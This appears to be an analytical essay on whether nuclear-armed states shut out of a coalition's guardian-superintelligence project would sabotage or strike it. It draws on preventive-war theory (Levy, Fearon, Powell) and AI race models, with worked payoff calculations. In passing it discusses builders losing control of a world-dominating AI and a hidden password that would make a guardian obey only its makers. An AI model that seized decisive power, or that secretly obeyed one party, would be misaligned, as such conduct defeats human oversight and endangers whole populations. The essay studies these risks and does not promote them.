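# Preventive attack by states excluded from a decisive AI project

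## What an excluded state would face

A superintelligence would be an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying, and some writers expect that the first state or alliance to have one could overpower all its rivals. A rival that agreed might try to wreck the project before it succeeded.

Suppose that a coalition of states announces that its superintelligence will be running within a year. The coalition says the system will only prevent certain dangers, including the building of any other superintelligence. A nuclear-armed rival has no part in building or directing the project and no veto over it, which makes it an excluded state. Its leaders have about a year to decide what to do.

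### A guardian that stops other AIs

An AI with this limited job is a guardian superintelligence. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes one called the "Sysop", a single superintelligence that would act as the underlying operating system for the whole solar system. Yudkowsky argued that if every new superintelligence ran its own territory by its own rules, most might be harmless, but eventually one would attack and take over everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. The Sysop would prevent this by blocking acts of aggression. In his example, a man could do what he liked with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, the Sysop would refuse the operation.

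Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed something more modest. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its goals would include helping to abolish disease and scarcity, and it would have a strong inhibition against acts that most people would oppose. It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that holds off runaway machine intelligence forever. The most important goal for an outsider is the nanny's mandate to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to do its work.

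In the kindest possible version of this arrangement, an excluded state keeps its territory, its laws and, at least at first, its missiles. It may not build a superintelligence, and because the guardian can enforce that rule only by watching, a foreign system inspects the state's laboratories and datacenters. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that defences against AI-driven drones, cyberattacks and propaganda will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. If he is right, a ban on rival AIs is also a ban on defence against the guardian and whoever directs it. The state would be safe only while the guardian stayed benign, and it would have no means of its own to ensure that. A defence ministry would also consider that the guardian's mandate might extend to the state's other weapons, a reading Goertzel does not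 discuss, since a missile that can hit the guardian's datacenters threatens its work.

He did see that installing the nanny would be politically difficult. It would take either unusual cooperation among the great powers or one party acting "without asking everybody else's permission", and he thought both were conceivable. He also considered the worry that the builders would secretly program the nanny to obey only them. He answered that others who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers for the password, so the developers had good reason not to try it. He meant this as reassurance, but to an excluded state it reads more like a forecast that distrust of a guardian leads to violence against the people who build it. His better remedy was an open, international and democratic project, which the excluded state in the example does not have.

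### Coalition control as a policy proposal

Goertzel and Yudkowsky wrote as futurists, but more recent proposals come from people who run AI companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei recommended an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI. Mateusz, who analyses the essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies the coalition's two kinds of leverage as "robust military superiority" and an offer to share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy.

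Amodei has since kept to the main points of this position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that if a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies became predominant in powerful AI, it could not only defend itself against autocracies but also "contain them" and limit their abuses of AI. He also wants to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. He published a further essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he conceives of cooperation there mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power.

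Amodei's coalition would contain its rivals with armies, intelligence services and trade controls that AI has made much stronger. He does not propose a guardian in Goertzel's sense, with a machine policing the world. A plan that comes closer to that idea appears in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Drawing on Amodei and on the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development everywhere. They advise against it and rate its risk of war as high. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also rejects the entente, as contrary to American security interests, and reports that some of those who favour the strategy privately call it "hegemony"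 or "crush China".

It matters a great deal to the coalition's own citizens whether power is held by a machine, as under a guardian, or by officials, as in an armed coalition. The difference matters less to the excluded state, because in either case foreigners would have decided which AI it may have.

### Decisive advantage and preventive attack

An excluded state fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014), his book, defines this in a passage quoted by Mateusz as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In practice, the holder would have a large enough lead to impose its will on all rivals.

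Not every lead in AI would threaten a nuclear power's deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue its adversaries in most contests while their nuclear deterrent still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also upset the nuclear balance. Its possible routes to a monopoly include sensors that locate hidden submarines and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Amodei also doubts that the deterrent would hold. Powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He grants that all of this may be infeasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on that. He is concerned with democracies facing an AI-armed autocracy, but planners in an excluded state could apply the same reasoning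 to their own position.

Mateusz doubts that such a complete advantage is achievable. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Nobody knows how far or how fast AI systems could improve their own successors, the process most people expect to produce a runaway lead. These are fair objections to any plan for spreading a country's values by force, but they are weaker against a guardian, which would only have to keep a foreign population from building one kind of machine, not govern it. The excluded state will also act on what it expects, so if its leaders wrongly believe that the advantage will be decisive, they have the same motive to attack as if they were right.

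Such an attack would normally be preventive, meaning that it would aim to stop a rival who is not about to attack from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. China had no bomb yet, but the United States worried about what China could do once it had one. A preemptive attack, by contrast, aims to forestall an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. The standard example is Israel's destruction of much of the Egyptian air force on the ground on 5 June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack.

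Writers on AI often blur pre-emptive and preventive attack. Mateusz, for example, describes a Chinese strike on an America close to decisive advantage as "pre-emptive", though on these definitions it would be preventive. The mistake is understandable, because the distinction is less clear when the target is a guardian. If switching the system on would itself end the excluded state's ability to resist, that state's leaders may see the switch-on date much as they would see the date of an invasion.

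### The alternatives to attack

The excluded state could choose to do nothing. This may be less bad than it sounds, because Goertzel's AI nanny would work to end disease and scarcity for everybody, and Amodei's entente would offer a share of the benefits in return for support. The state could instead bargain for a role in the project, such as a seat on the body that instructs the guardian, the right to place inspectors inside the project, or a veto.

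An excluded state can speed up its own AI project, but a year is very little time for that. Amodei puts China several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so the leader's margin may grow. Stealing the trained system would be quicker, and the state could run the copy on whatever chips it has. But as Amodei notes of countries that merely host large datacenters, being able to run a frontier system does not make a state able to develop a better one. The state might therefore be level with the leader for only a few months. It can also build up its other forces, with more warheads or better-hidden launchers, and hope that its deterrent survives whatever the guardian can do.

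The excluded state could also attack the project, through either sabotage or a kinetic strike. Sabotage is covert or deniable, such as a cyber operation or damage and delay caused by people inside the project. A kinetic strike openly destroys facilities with missiles, bombs or drones. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on the threat of both.

Attack makes sense for an excluded state only if it is better than every alternative. Much writing on the subject compares it only with surrender, which makes attack look more likely than it is. In an invented example, the leaders value their present position at 100, life under the foreign guardian at 30, a partial share in the project at 60, and the gamble of sabotage at 50. They prefer sabotage to acceptance, but they should still negotiate for a share. If they do not believe the coalition will honour the deal, however, its value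 to them might drop to 35, which would make sabotage their best choice.

A state can also combine these choices, for example by negotiating while it steals or by using sabotage to gain time for its own project. The value of an attack that only delays the guardian depends on what the state can do with the delay. If the state is too far behind to catch up and has no hope of a better bargain, it will face the same decision a year or two later, against a more alert coalition.

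### Five conditions for an attack

For attack to come out ahead of everything else, five things have to hold.

1. The state expects the coalition's advantage to be large and lasting. A lead that will fade in a few years is a reason to wait, or to catch up.
2. It sees the project coming. The coalition in the example made an announcement, and a real one might keep quiet. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that if a project found its AI suddenly improving at great speed, he would want its staff to call one specialist, and would want that specialist to tell nobody else, himself included. Amodei adds that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment at which to respond.
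3. It distrusts the coalition's assurances. Part of the difficulty is what theorists of war call the commitment problem: a coalition that will soon be much stronger cannot bind itself now to restraint later. But good faith would not be enough either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival is in danger if the project succeeds and also if its builders lose control of the AI, so the state has to trust the coalition's engineering as well as its intentions.
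4. It can disable the project, or at least delay it by a useful amount. Barnett and Scher think that rivals can probably both see and sabotage AI projects while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and they warn that this could change.
5. The price is bearable. The coalition may have nuclear weapons too, and it would have every reason to retaliate.

If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they are not independent. A state with agents inside the project is better able to anticipate it and to damage it, which raises the chance that all five hold. But the surest ways to stop the project are probably the most likely to start a war, so a state that meets the fourth condition by using missiles may fail to meet the fifth.

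The first condition also affects the others. Mateusz observes that even a state which thinks it will probably win the race has some incentive to strike, to bring its chance of losing close to zero. Leaders who expect a more complete defeat will accept greater losses and worse odds to avoid it.

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project for these reasons, so the evidence on whether one would is indirect. It comes from theories and models of conflict, war games, expert estimates, the conduct of governments so far, and the history of nuclear programs, which is the closest thing to a precedent. The nuclear history is an imperfect guide because several states have held nuclear weapons at the same time, while a guardian would be meant to prevent a second guardian from ever existing.

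## Theories of preventive war

Political scientists disagree about who starts the war when the balance of power between two states is changing. Some blame the rising state, and others blame the state that expects to fall. A state shut out of a guardian project could be rising and still expect to fall.

### The challenger and the declining state

Power-transition theory attributes major war to the rising state. A. F. K. Organski set it out in his textbook *World Politics* and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In this theory, a dominant state runs the international order and gets most of the benefits. Major war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes this order grows until it approaches or overtakes the dominant state in power. According to *The American Interest* (2018), as the challenger gains strength, it expands its idea of its national interests and stops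 tolerating constraints it used to accept, until its ambitions collide with those of the established powers.

A state that will be stronger next year has a good reason to wait until then to attack. The political scientist Jack Levy therefore argued, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), that a narrowing gap changes the stronger state's incentives more than the challenger's. The stronger state's motive to attack depends on how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and whether it could win now with acceptable losses. Levy's later commentary, *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". Dale Copeland's theory of "dynamic differentials" (2000) also rests on the fear of decline.

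Levy prefers to treat the preventive motive as one cause of war among several. He can think of no war for which it was sufficient on its own, and he points out that Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which is probably too strong.

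### A rising state that is about to fall

A country like China, whose economy and armed forces have grown for decades, is a challenger in Organski's terms and gains by waiting. If a coalition led by the United States announced a guardian, China's leaders might expect to lose within a year most of the bargaining power their country had gained over forty years. They would have a declining state's reasons to attack, even though every ordinary measure of their power was still rising.

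Levy's account of preventive war can apply to states excluded from a decisive AI project. He defines decline relative to a particular rival, so a state that is growing in absolute terms can still have a preventive motive if its rival is growing faster. The rival does not have to overtake it. Levy thinks limited shifts are most dangerous when they cross an important threshold of military power, such as the acquisition of nuclear weapons, and he lists technological breakthroughs among the causes of sudden "step-level" shifts.

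Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a good historical parallel. Japan was a rising power, but its leaders feared that Russia could bring far more force to East Asia once it finished the trans-Siberian railway. According to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, provided the attack began immediately.

Both sides can have preventive motives at the same time. Levy suggests that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 partly to secure its regional dominance while it still could, and that the United States had been putting pressure on Japan partly to protect its own global position. With AI, American leaders might fear Chinese growth while Chinese leaders fear an American guardian, giving each a reason to act early. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash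 (2025) consider war over AGI unlikely, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

### The commitment problem

Fear of decline does not explain a war by itself, because fighting is destructive and both sides should prefer a deal. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning everything in dispute, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40%. Fearon asks why rational leaders would ever fail to find such a split.

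He gives two main answers. One is that leaders have private information about their own strength and reasons to lie about it. In 1904 the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them how good its army was, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A coalition would have a similar problem, because opening its datacenters to prove that the guardian was harmless would also show saboteurs where to strike.

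Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which arises even when both states have complete information. To avoid an attack now, the rising state promises to be generous later. But once it is stronger it can get better terms, and no court or police force exists to hold it to its promise. The declining state can foresee this, and in Fearon's account it attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept after its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion.

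A state can have a motive for preventive war even if it does not think its rival is wicked. Fearon gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which would have reduced competition among oil sellers and raised prices whatever Saddam Hussein intended. Similarly, a coalition of decent people would drive a harder bargain over trade or disputed islands if it had a guardian.

Repeated interaction often makes promises credible, because a cheat loses the benefits of future cooperation. Fearon shows why this may fail with the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is shot and has no later chance to punish him. An excluded state that let the guardian start and then found the terms intolerable would similarly have little or no chance to retaliate.

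*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the period before one state gets superintelligence. It argues that both, especially the commitment problem, contribute to a significant risk of war. The size of the risk depends on how much power shifts and on the costs of fighting.

### When war pays

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalised Fearon's argument. It argues that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

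The two sides divide a prize worth 1 every year. The excluded state, the declining side, would win a war with probability p1 now and with a smaller probability p2 once the guardian is running. Whoever wins takes the whole prize every year from then on. Leaders value next year's prize at d times this year's, where the discount factor d is a little below 1, so the stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − d) today. A war reduces the excluded state's payoff by cD and the coalition's by cR, once each.

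If the excluded state fights now, it can expect p1/(1 − d) − cD.

If it holds off, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, 1. Next year the coalition could fight and expect (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − cR. Nobody would believe a promise that left the coalition with less than this, since it could always do better by fighting. The most it can credibly leave to the excluded state is therefore the rest of the stream, p2/(1 − d) + cR, and because that starts next year it is worth d times as much today. War pays if

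p1/(1 − d) − cD > 1 + d[p2/(1 − d) + cR]

Suppose that d is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10. Let p1 be 0.5, the Japanese chief of staff's estimate, and let cR be 1. War now is worth 5 − cD to the state. If the guardian would cut the state's chances to 0.05, the best credible peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 1), or 2.35, so the state does better by fighting whenever cD is below 2.65. If the guardian would cut them only to 0.35, the best credible peace is worth 5.05, and the state does better by accepting it even if cD is zero.

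Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a good deal:

| What happens to the excluded state | War pays if cD is below |
|---|---|
| Its chances fall to 0.05 within a year | 2.65 |
| They fall to 0.05 in equal steps over three years | about 1.2 |
| They fall to 0.05 in equal steps over six years | never pays |
| They fall to 0.05 within a year, and a later war would cost the coalition nothing | 3.55 |
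| They fall to 0.35 within a year | never pays |
| They fall to 0.05 or 0.35 within a year, and the coalition dictates the later terms | 4 |

The faster power shifts, the less the coalition can concede to the excluded state. In a slow shift, it can concede everything in dispute for several years while the excluded state is still strong enough to insist on it, but in a fast shift it has only one chance to make concessions. Levy adds that a rapid shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. He also expects states to react more strongly to a shift that looks permanent. British leaders in the mid-1930s tolerated Germany's growing strength largely because they thought its advantage would be temporary. A guardian that prevents any second guardian would make the shift in power about as permanent as possible.

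The inequality above assumes that the coalition offers everything it credibly can. The last row of the table comes from Fearon's model, in which the rising side makes the demands and leaves the other side only what it could get by fighting, minus its losses from fighting. Even the milder fall to 0.35 then makes war worthwhile for the excluded state, unless its losses would be large. Its decision therefore depends heavily on how hard it expects the coalition to bargain after winning, which is difficult to know in advance.

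Leaders who care little about the future will not attack. When d is 0.5, war brings 1 − cD, which is less than the 1 that this year's prize alone is worth. Levy mentions a related argument that democratic politicians must bear the political damage from a war fought now but can leave the harm from delay to their successors. He also cites evidence that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which would make an attack more likely.

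### Nuclear costs

All these thresholds are small compared with the losses from a nuclear war. The whole stream of prizes is worth only 10, and an even chance of winning it is worth 5. A state with an even chance would therefore do better to give up everything permanently than to fight if cD is above 5. If cD is above 10, even certain victory is not worth fighting for. Powell's model, in which war destroys a fraction of everything at stake, gives a similar result. If fighting destroys a fifth, the state's chance of winning has to fall by more than 0.25 before war is worthwhile. If it destroys half or more, no power shift is large enough to justify war. Bismarck, whom Levy quotes, called preventive war "suicide for fear of death", which is close to literally true of a war against a nuclear-armed coalition.

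That rules out choosing a nuclear war outright, but not a limited attack that might lead to one. Suppose leaders count a nuclear war as a loss of 100 and think a strike on the project carries a 2% chance of causing it. The expected loss is 2, which is still below 2.65. At 3%, the expected loss is 3 and the strike is no longer worthwhile. The decision may therefore depend on whether a general estimates the risk at 2% or 3%, and generals have no good way to tell which is right.

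The excluded state's incentive to attack also depends on the coalition's nuclear risk. If the state's missiles would still work after the guardian was running, a later war would be ruinous for the coalition too. The coalition could not credibly threaten one, so it would have to leave the state a large share, and the state would have little reason to attack now. Peace is least likely if the guardian makes the missiles useless, because that lowers both p2 and cR.

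Fearon himself doubts that this will happen. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not give anyone a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in the real world. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect their controls from outside networks and find other ways to deliver them. These arguments are strong for AGI, but it is less clear how well they apply to a superintelligence that can work on the problem for years. Karl Mueller notes in another chapter that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if the strike is technically infeasible.

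The calculations so far also omit the danger, which Hendrycks and colleagues stress, that the builders lose control of their AI. If the excluded state's leaders put the chance of this at one in four and count it as a further loss of 100, the expected loss, discounted by a year, is 22.5. An attack with an even chance of stopping the project halves that expected loss, which raises the break-even cost from 2.65 to 13.9. Leaders who believed this would accept a nearly 14% chance of nuclear war. But the coalition's people would die in the same disaster, so if the coalition shared the estimate, it would stop voluntarily. This reason for attack therefore applies only when the two sides disagree about how dangerous the project is, and at present experts disagree about that even within a single country.

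### Sabotage that only buys time

War permanently settles the dispute in these calculations, but sabotage usually would not. For a limited strike on a program that is about to cross a threshold, Levy asks how likely and how harmful a response would be, whether the strike would set the program back, and how soon the target could rebuild. If the target could rebuild in a few years, he thinks the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk.

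Under the same assumptions, the excluded state has much less to gain from delaying the project than from a decisive war. Suppose its present strength gets it half the prize, or 0.5 a year. After the shift it can expect 1.5 in total, equivalent to 0.15 a year, so each year of delay preserves 0.35. A two-year delay is worth about 0.6 today, and sabotage with an even chance of achieving it is worth about 0.3. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile only if the total expected loss, including from retaliation, is below 0.3. The equivalent limit for a decisive war is 3.15 if the coalition offers nothing this year.

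Sabotage also involves much smaller losses than war, so it may still be the better choice. But the coalition could outbid a gain of 0.3, because giving the state the whole of this year's prize would add 0.5 to its income. Sabotage is covert, however, so a coalition that paid the state to refrain could not easily tell whether the next fire or failed training run was an accident, and the state could take the payment and continue the sabotage.

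If the two years also gave the excluded state a 30% chance of catching up for good, the value of the attempt would rise from 0.3 to almost 0.7, more than the coalition can match with a year's prize. A close second in the race is therefore the state most tempted by sabotage, though it might also expect to win without it. Formal models of AI races cover this choice in more detail.

### Visible and hidden projects

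The discussion so far has treated the power shift as given, but someone decides to build a guardian. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that this matters, and that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment rather than economic growth. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Their economies were growing rapidly relative to the American one, but this did not alarm US officials because neither country built a powerful military. Iran's economy was if anything declining, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position.

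A weapons program takes years, so a rival that can see it can attack before the weapons are ready. A state that expects such an attack has no reason to start the program. In the example above, suppose that each side would lose 1 in a war. An excluded state that saw the coalition building a guardian would attack, because war is worth 4 to it and the best credible peace only 2.35. The coalition would also get 4 from that war, but it keeps half the prize, worth 5, if it never starts the project. So it does not build, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace prevails when the investment is perfectly visible.

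Hidden projects can lead to war because a state that can arm in secret may be tempted to present its rival with an accomplished fact, and the rival, knowing this, may strike on suspicion. Suppose the excluded state loses nothing by waiting if there is no secret guardian, and a coalition that has one offers the state nothing. At a war cost of 1, attacking is worthwhile once the state's leaders think there is about a one-in-three chance that the project exists. At a war cost of 2, they would need to think the chance is about 63%. Some of these attacks would hit coalitions that had no such project. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration launched to stop a nuclear program that turned out not to exist.

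In an exchange mentioned in the comments under Kocher's article, the political scientist David Lake objected that everyone in the administration and almost everyone outside it believed Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, so it is hard to see where the uncertainty was. This is a fair criticism of using the case as an example of leaders weighing the odds. It is a weaker objection to the idea that hidden programs are dangerous, because people who could have seen clearly into Iraq would not have been so wrong.

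The argument about visible projects is weaker for AI because it requires a threat of war that the builder believes. Kocher describes the state making the threat as the more powerful one, but a guardian project would probably belong to the more powerful side. If the excluded state's losses from war would exceed 3.15 in the example, its threat is not credible, so the coalition can build openly and there is peace only because the excluded state has given up.

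The purpose of a datacenter is also harder to identify. A large one may run office software in the morning and train a guardian at night. Iran always said that its nuclear program was peaceful, but Kocher notes that it would have said so whether or not this was true. An AI company's claim that its new datacenter is for customers is equally hard to check, and the company may not yet know what it will train there.

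### Promises made before the guardian exists

A coalition that wanted to avoid a preventive attack would promise to rule kindly and share the benefits, and it might be sincere. But the excluded state would still be relying on the coalition's future governments to keep that promise. One of Powell's examples of the commitment problem is that one American Congress cannot bind the next. A guardian AI might last for centuries, in which case most of the people who would direct it have not been born yet.

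Some scholars have studied whether a rising state can prove its good intentions. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether its interests and the riser's really conflict. If the decliner trusts too easily, a hostile riser has a strong incentive to act friendly until it is powerful. If the decliner instead adopts limited containment, short of war, a hostile riser gains less by pretending, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. The paper concludes that preventive war is then rational only when the decliner knows that the riser's goals are incompatible with its own.

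Yoder's result is encouraging for ordinary power shifts, which take decades and give both sides plenty of time to observe each other's behaviour. An excluded state with a year to decide would see very little of the coalition's behaviour. It would also already know that their goals are incompatible on one point, because the coalition has announced that nobody else may have a guardian. The result would help most with a state that never wanted a guardian and worries only about how the coalition would behave.

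Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes remove the motive for attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. In classical balance-of-power politics, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Such a transfer works by changing who would win a later war. The excluded state would welcome medicines and money from a guardian, but the coalition could cut them off, and they would barely change p2. Giving the excluded state its own copy of the system would raise p2 a great deal. In the example, raising p2 from 0.05 to 0.35 is enough to make war pointless if the coalition also offers all it credibly can. But the guardian is meant to prevent any second copy outside the coalition's control. The remaining options are up-front payments, a deterrent that the guardian agrees not to interfere with, or a share in controlling the guardian.

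Mueller's chapter recommends several ways to reassure a potential attacker, including transparency and technology-sharing agreements. Unless the coalition shared a full copy of its AI, these agreements would work best if it carried them out early, while the excluded state could still respond to a breach.

### Could the AI enforce the promise?

Fearon's dilemma exists because no third party can guarantee agreements between states. His gunslingers could live in peace if the town had an effective sheriff, and a guardian might play that role for states. If the coalition built its promise into the system, so that the guardian protected the excluded state's rights even against the coalition, a change of government would no longer threaten the promise. Human institutions have never offered a solution to the commitment problem quite like this one.

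For the guardian's promise to be credible, the excluded state would have to be able to check, before the guardian started, that the promise was built in. Engineers train today's large AI systems rather than writing them line by line, so an inspector couldn't confirm the promise by reading the code. The inspector would also have to rule out a hidden password, which Goertzel worried the builders of his AI nanny might include. The guardian would then have to keep the promise even after it had improved itself or its builders had tried to change it. An excluded state that doubts the coalition's engineering will also doubt that the promise would last.

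Timing is also a problem, because a guardian can't enforce anything until it is running, and by then the coalition no longer needs the excluded state's consent. In the months before that, when an attack is still possible, the agreement rests on the coalition's word, as it would without a guardian. The excluded state could insist on having its own inspectors in the building and its own key to the launch. Agreeing to this would make the coalition's promise much more believable, but it would also give the state a veto, so the state would no longer be excluded.

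The guardian could settle every later dispute between the two sides, but it could not help with the bargain that allows it to exist. A partial guarantee of the excluded state's safety might still be enough to prevent an attack. In the example, the coalition only has to raise the state's prospects from 2.35 to slightly more than the value of war, which is 3 if war costs the state 2.

### Waiting for someone else to attack

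The theory so far has two players, but a real guardian would exclude many states, perhaps including several with nuclear weapons. If any one of them stopped the project, all of them would benefit, while only the attacker would bear the burden of the attack. Each would therefore prefer to let another state attack.

Excluding more states can make a coalition's project less likely to be attacked. Suppose that stopping the project adds 2 to every excluded state's payoff, that attacking subtracts 1 from the attacker's, and that any attack succeeds. A single excluded state would attack. If there are two, and both reason in the same way, each attacks with a probability of 50%, so there is a 75% chance that at least one does. With five, each attacks with a probability of about 16%, and the chance of at least one attack falls to 58%.

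Levy, following Copeland, gives a further reason for a state not to attack. Attacking a rival also weakens the attacker, and other powers may take advantage. This matters more when there are several strong states than when two are much stronger than the rest. If Russia and China were both outside the project, each would have to consider, before attacking the coalition, what the other would do during the war.

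The excluded states could attack together, but the historian Alfred Vagts, whom Levy cites, thought that alliances cannot easily undertake preventive wars, which he saw as essentially the work of a single autocratic power that acts alone or dominates its partners. Levy allows one main exception, when the rising state has a revolutionary ideology that threatens the other powers at home as well as abroad, as France did in 1792. An AI that would police every country's laboratories might frighten governments in a similar way. The coalition behind the project could break up an opposing alliance by offering some of its members a place in the project. Amodei's plan to share benefits with a growing group of countries would have roughly this effect, whether or not he intends it.

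Free-riding is weakest when one excluded state is much stronger than the rest. That state has the most to lose and the best chance of success, and all the states know that no other will act if it does not. Free-riding is also weaker when the attack is sabotage, which is cheap enough for several states to try without consulting each other. A state that waits for others to act may still suffer retaliation if the coalition cannot tell who damaged its datacenter.

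## Models of technology races in which a rival can attack

In bargaining models of preventive war, one state grows stronger and the other decides whether to fight. In race models, both states develop the technology, and the question is how fast and how carefully each will work. Most race models don't include the option to attack, so they bear on preventive attack indirectly, by showing how badly a state can expect to do if it can only race.

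### Knowing how close the rival is

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a level of research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the two states if its rival wins and the technology works.

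When each state knows the other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader takes no risk.

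Knowing a rival's progress can make competitors calmer or more reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. Their example is the American satellite program, which President Eisenhower did not treat as urgent until the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed how close the race was.

They mention that a rival might attack to prevent a shift in power, but leave this out of the model and study accidents instead. Their payoffs can still be used to estimate the temptation to attack. In the case above, the excluded state, as the laggard, gets 0.05 when the gap is 0.45, and never more than 0.1 however large the gap. Suppose it values a halt to both projects at 0.5. An attack with a 30% chance of forcing that halt is worth at least 0.15 before any retaliation, which is more than the state can get by racing.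 A wide and well-known gap makes an accident less likely but does little to remove the laggard's motive for attack.

The timing of an attack also depends on what the rival knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives unreliable information about another state's arms program. In the model, the strong state's estimate of the time to completion predicts preventive war better than the program's existence does. On this account, a rival could tolerate AI research for years and still attack a project it believes is a year from completion.

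*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over many periods. In each period, a state either deploys the technology or waits to understand it better, and a laggard may catch up by luck. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not deploy a risky version unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard deploys one without catching up, because this is its only chance of winning. The relevant part of the model does not include an attack either, but a government that would risk a disaster on its own territory to win would presumably also consider sabotaging the leader.

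### Attacking on uncertain intelligence

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models two states, one of which can attack the other. The first state secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. If it does not build one, it can open its facilities to prove this. Its rival has an intelligence system that reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a probability that both states know. After receiving the report, the rival decides whether to attack.

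Some states can open their facilities cheaply, while others would rather be attacked than open them. Saddam Hussein is the authors' example of a reluctant leader, since admitting that he had no weapons of mass destruction would have weakened him at home and in front of Iran. The attacker does not know which type it faces. These are the payoffs in the article's worked example, with the suspected builder's first:

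| The suspected builder | If the other state does not attack | If it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a bomb | 1, 0 | 0, 0.7 |
| Does not build, and stays closed | 0.15, 1 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| Does not build, and opens at low cost | 0.135, 1 | does not arise |

In the example, 90% of states are reluctant to open, and the intelligence is right 80% of the time. A reluctant state builds a bomb 82% of the time. The attacker always strikes after a report of a bomb and strikes 37.5% of the time after a report that there is none. Overall, the chance of an attack is 73%. Some of these attacks hit a state that has no bomb, even after the attacker has received a correct report. The attacker distrusts reports that there is no bomb because it knows that states are tempted to build when intelligence is weak.

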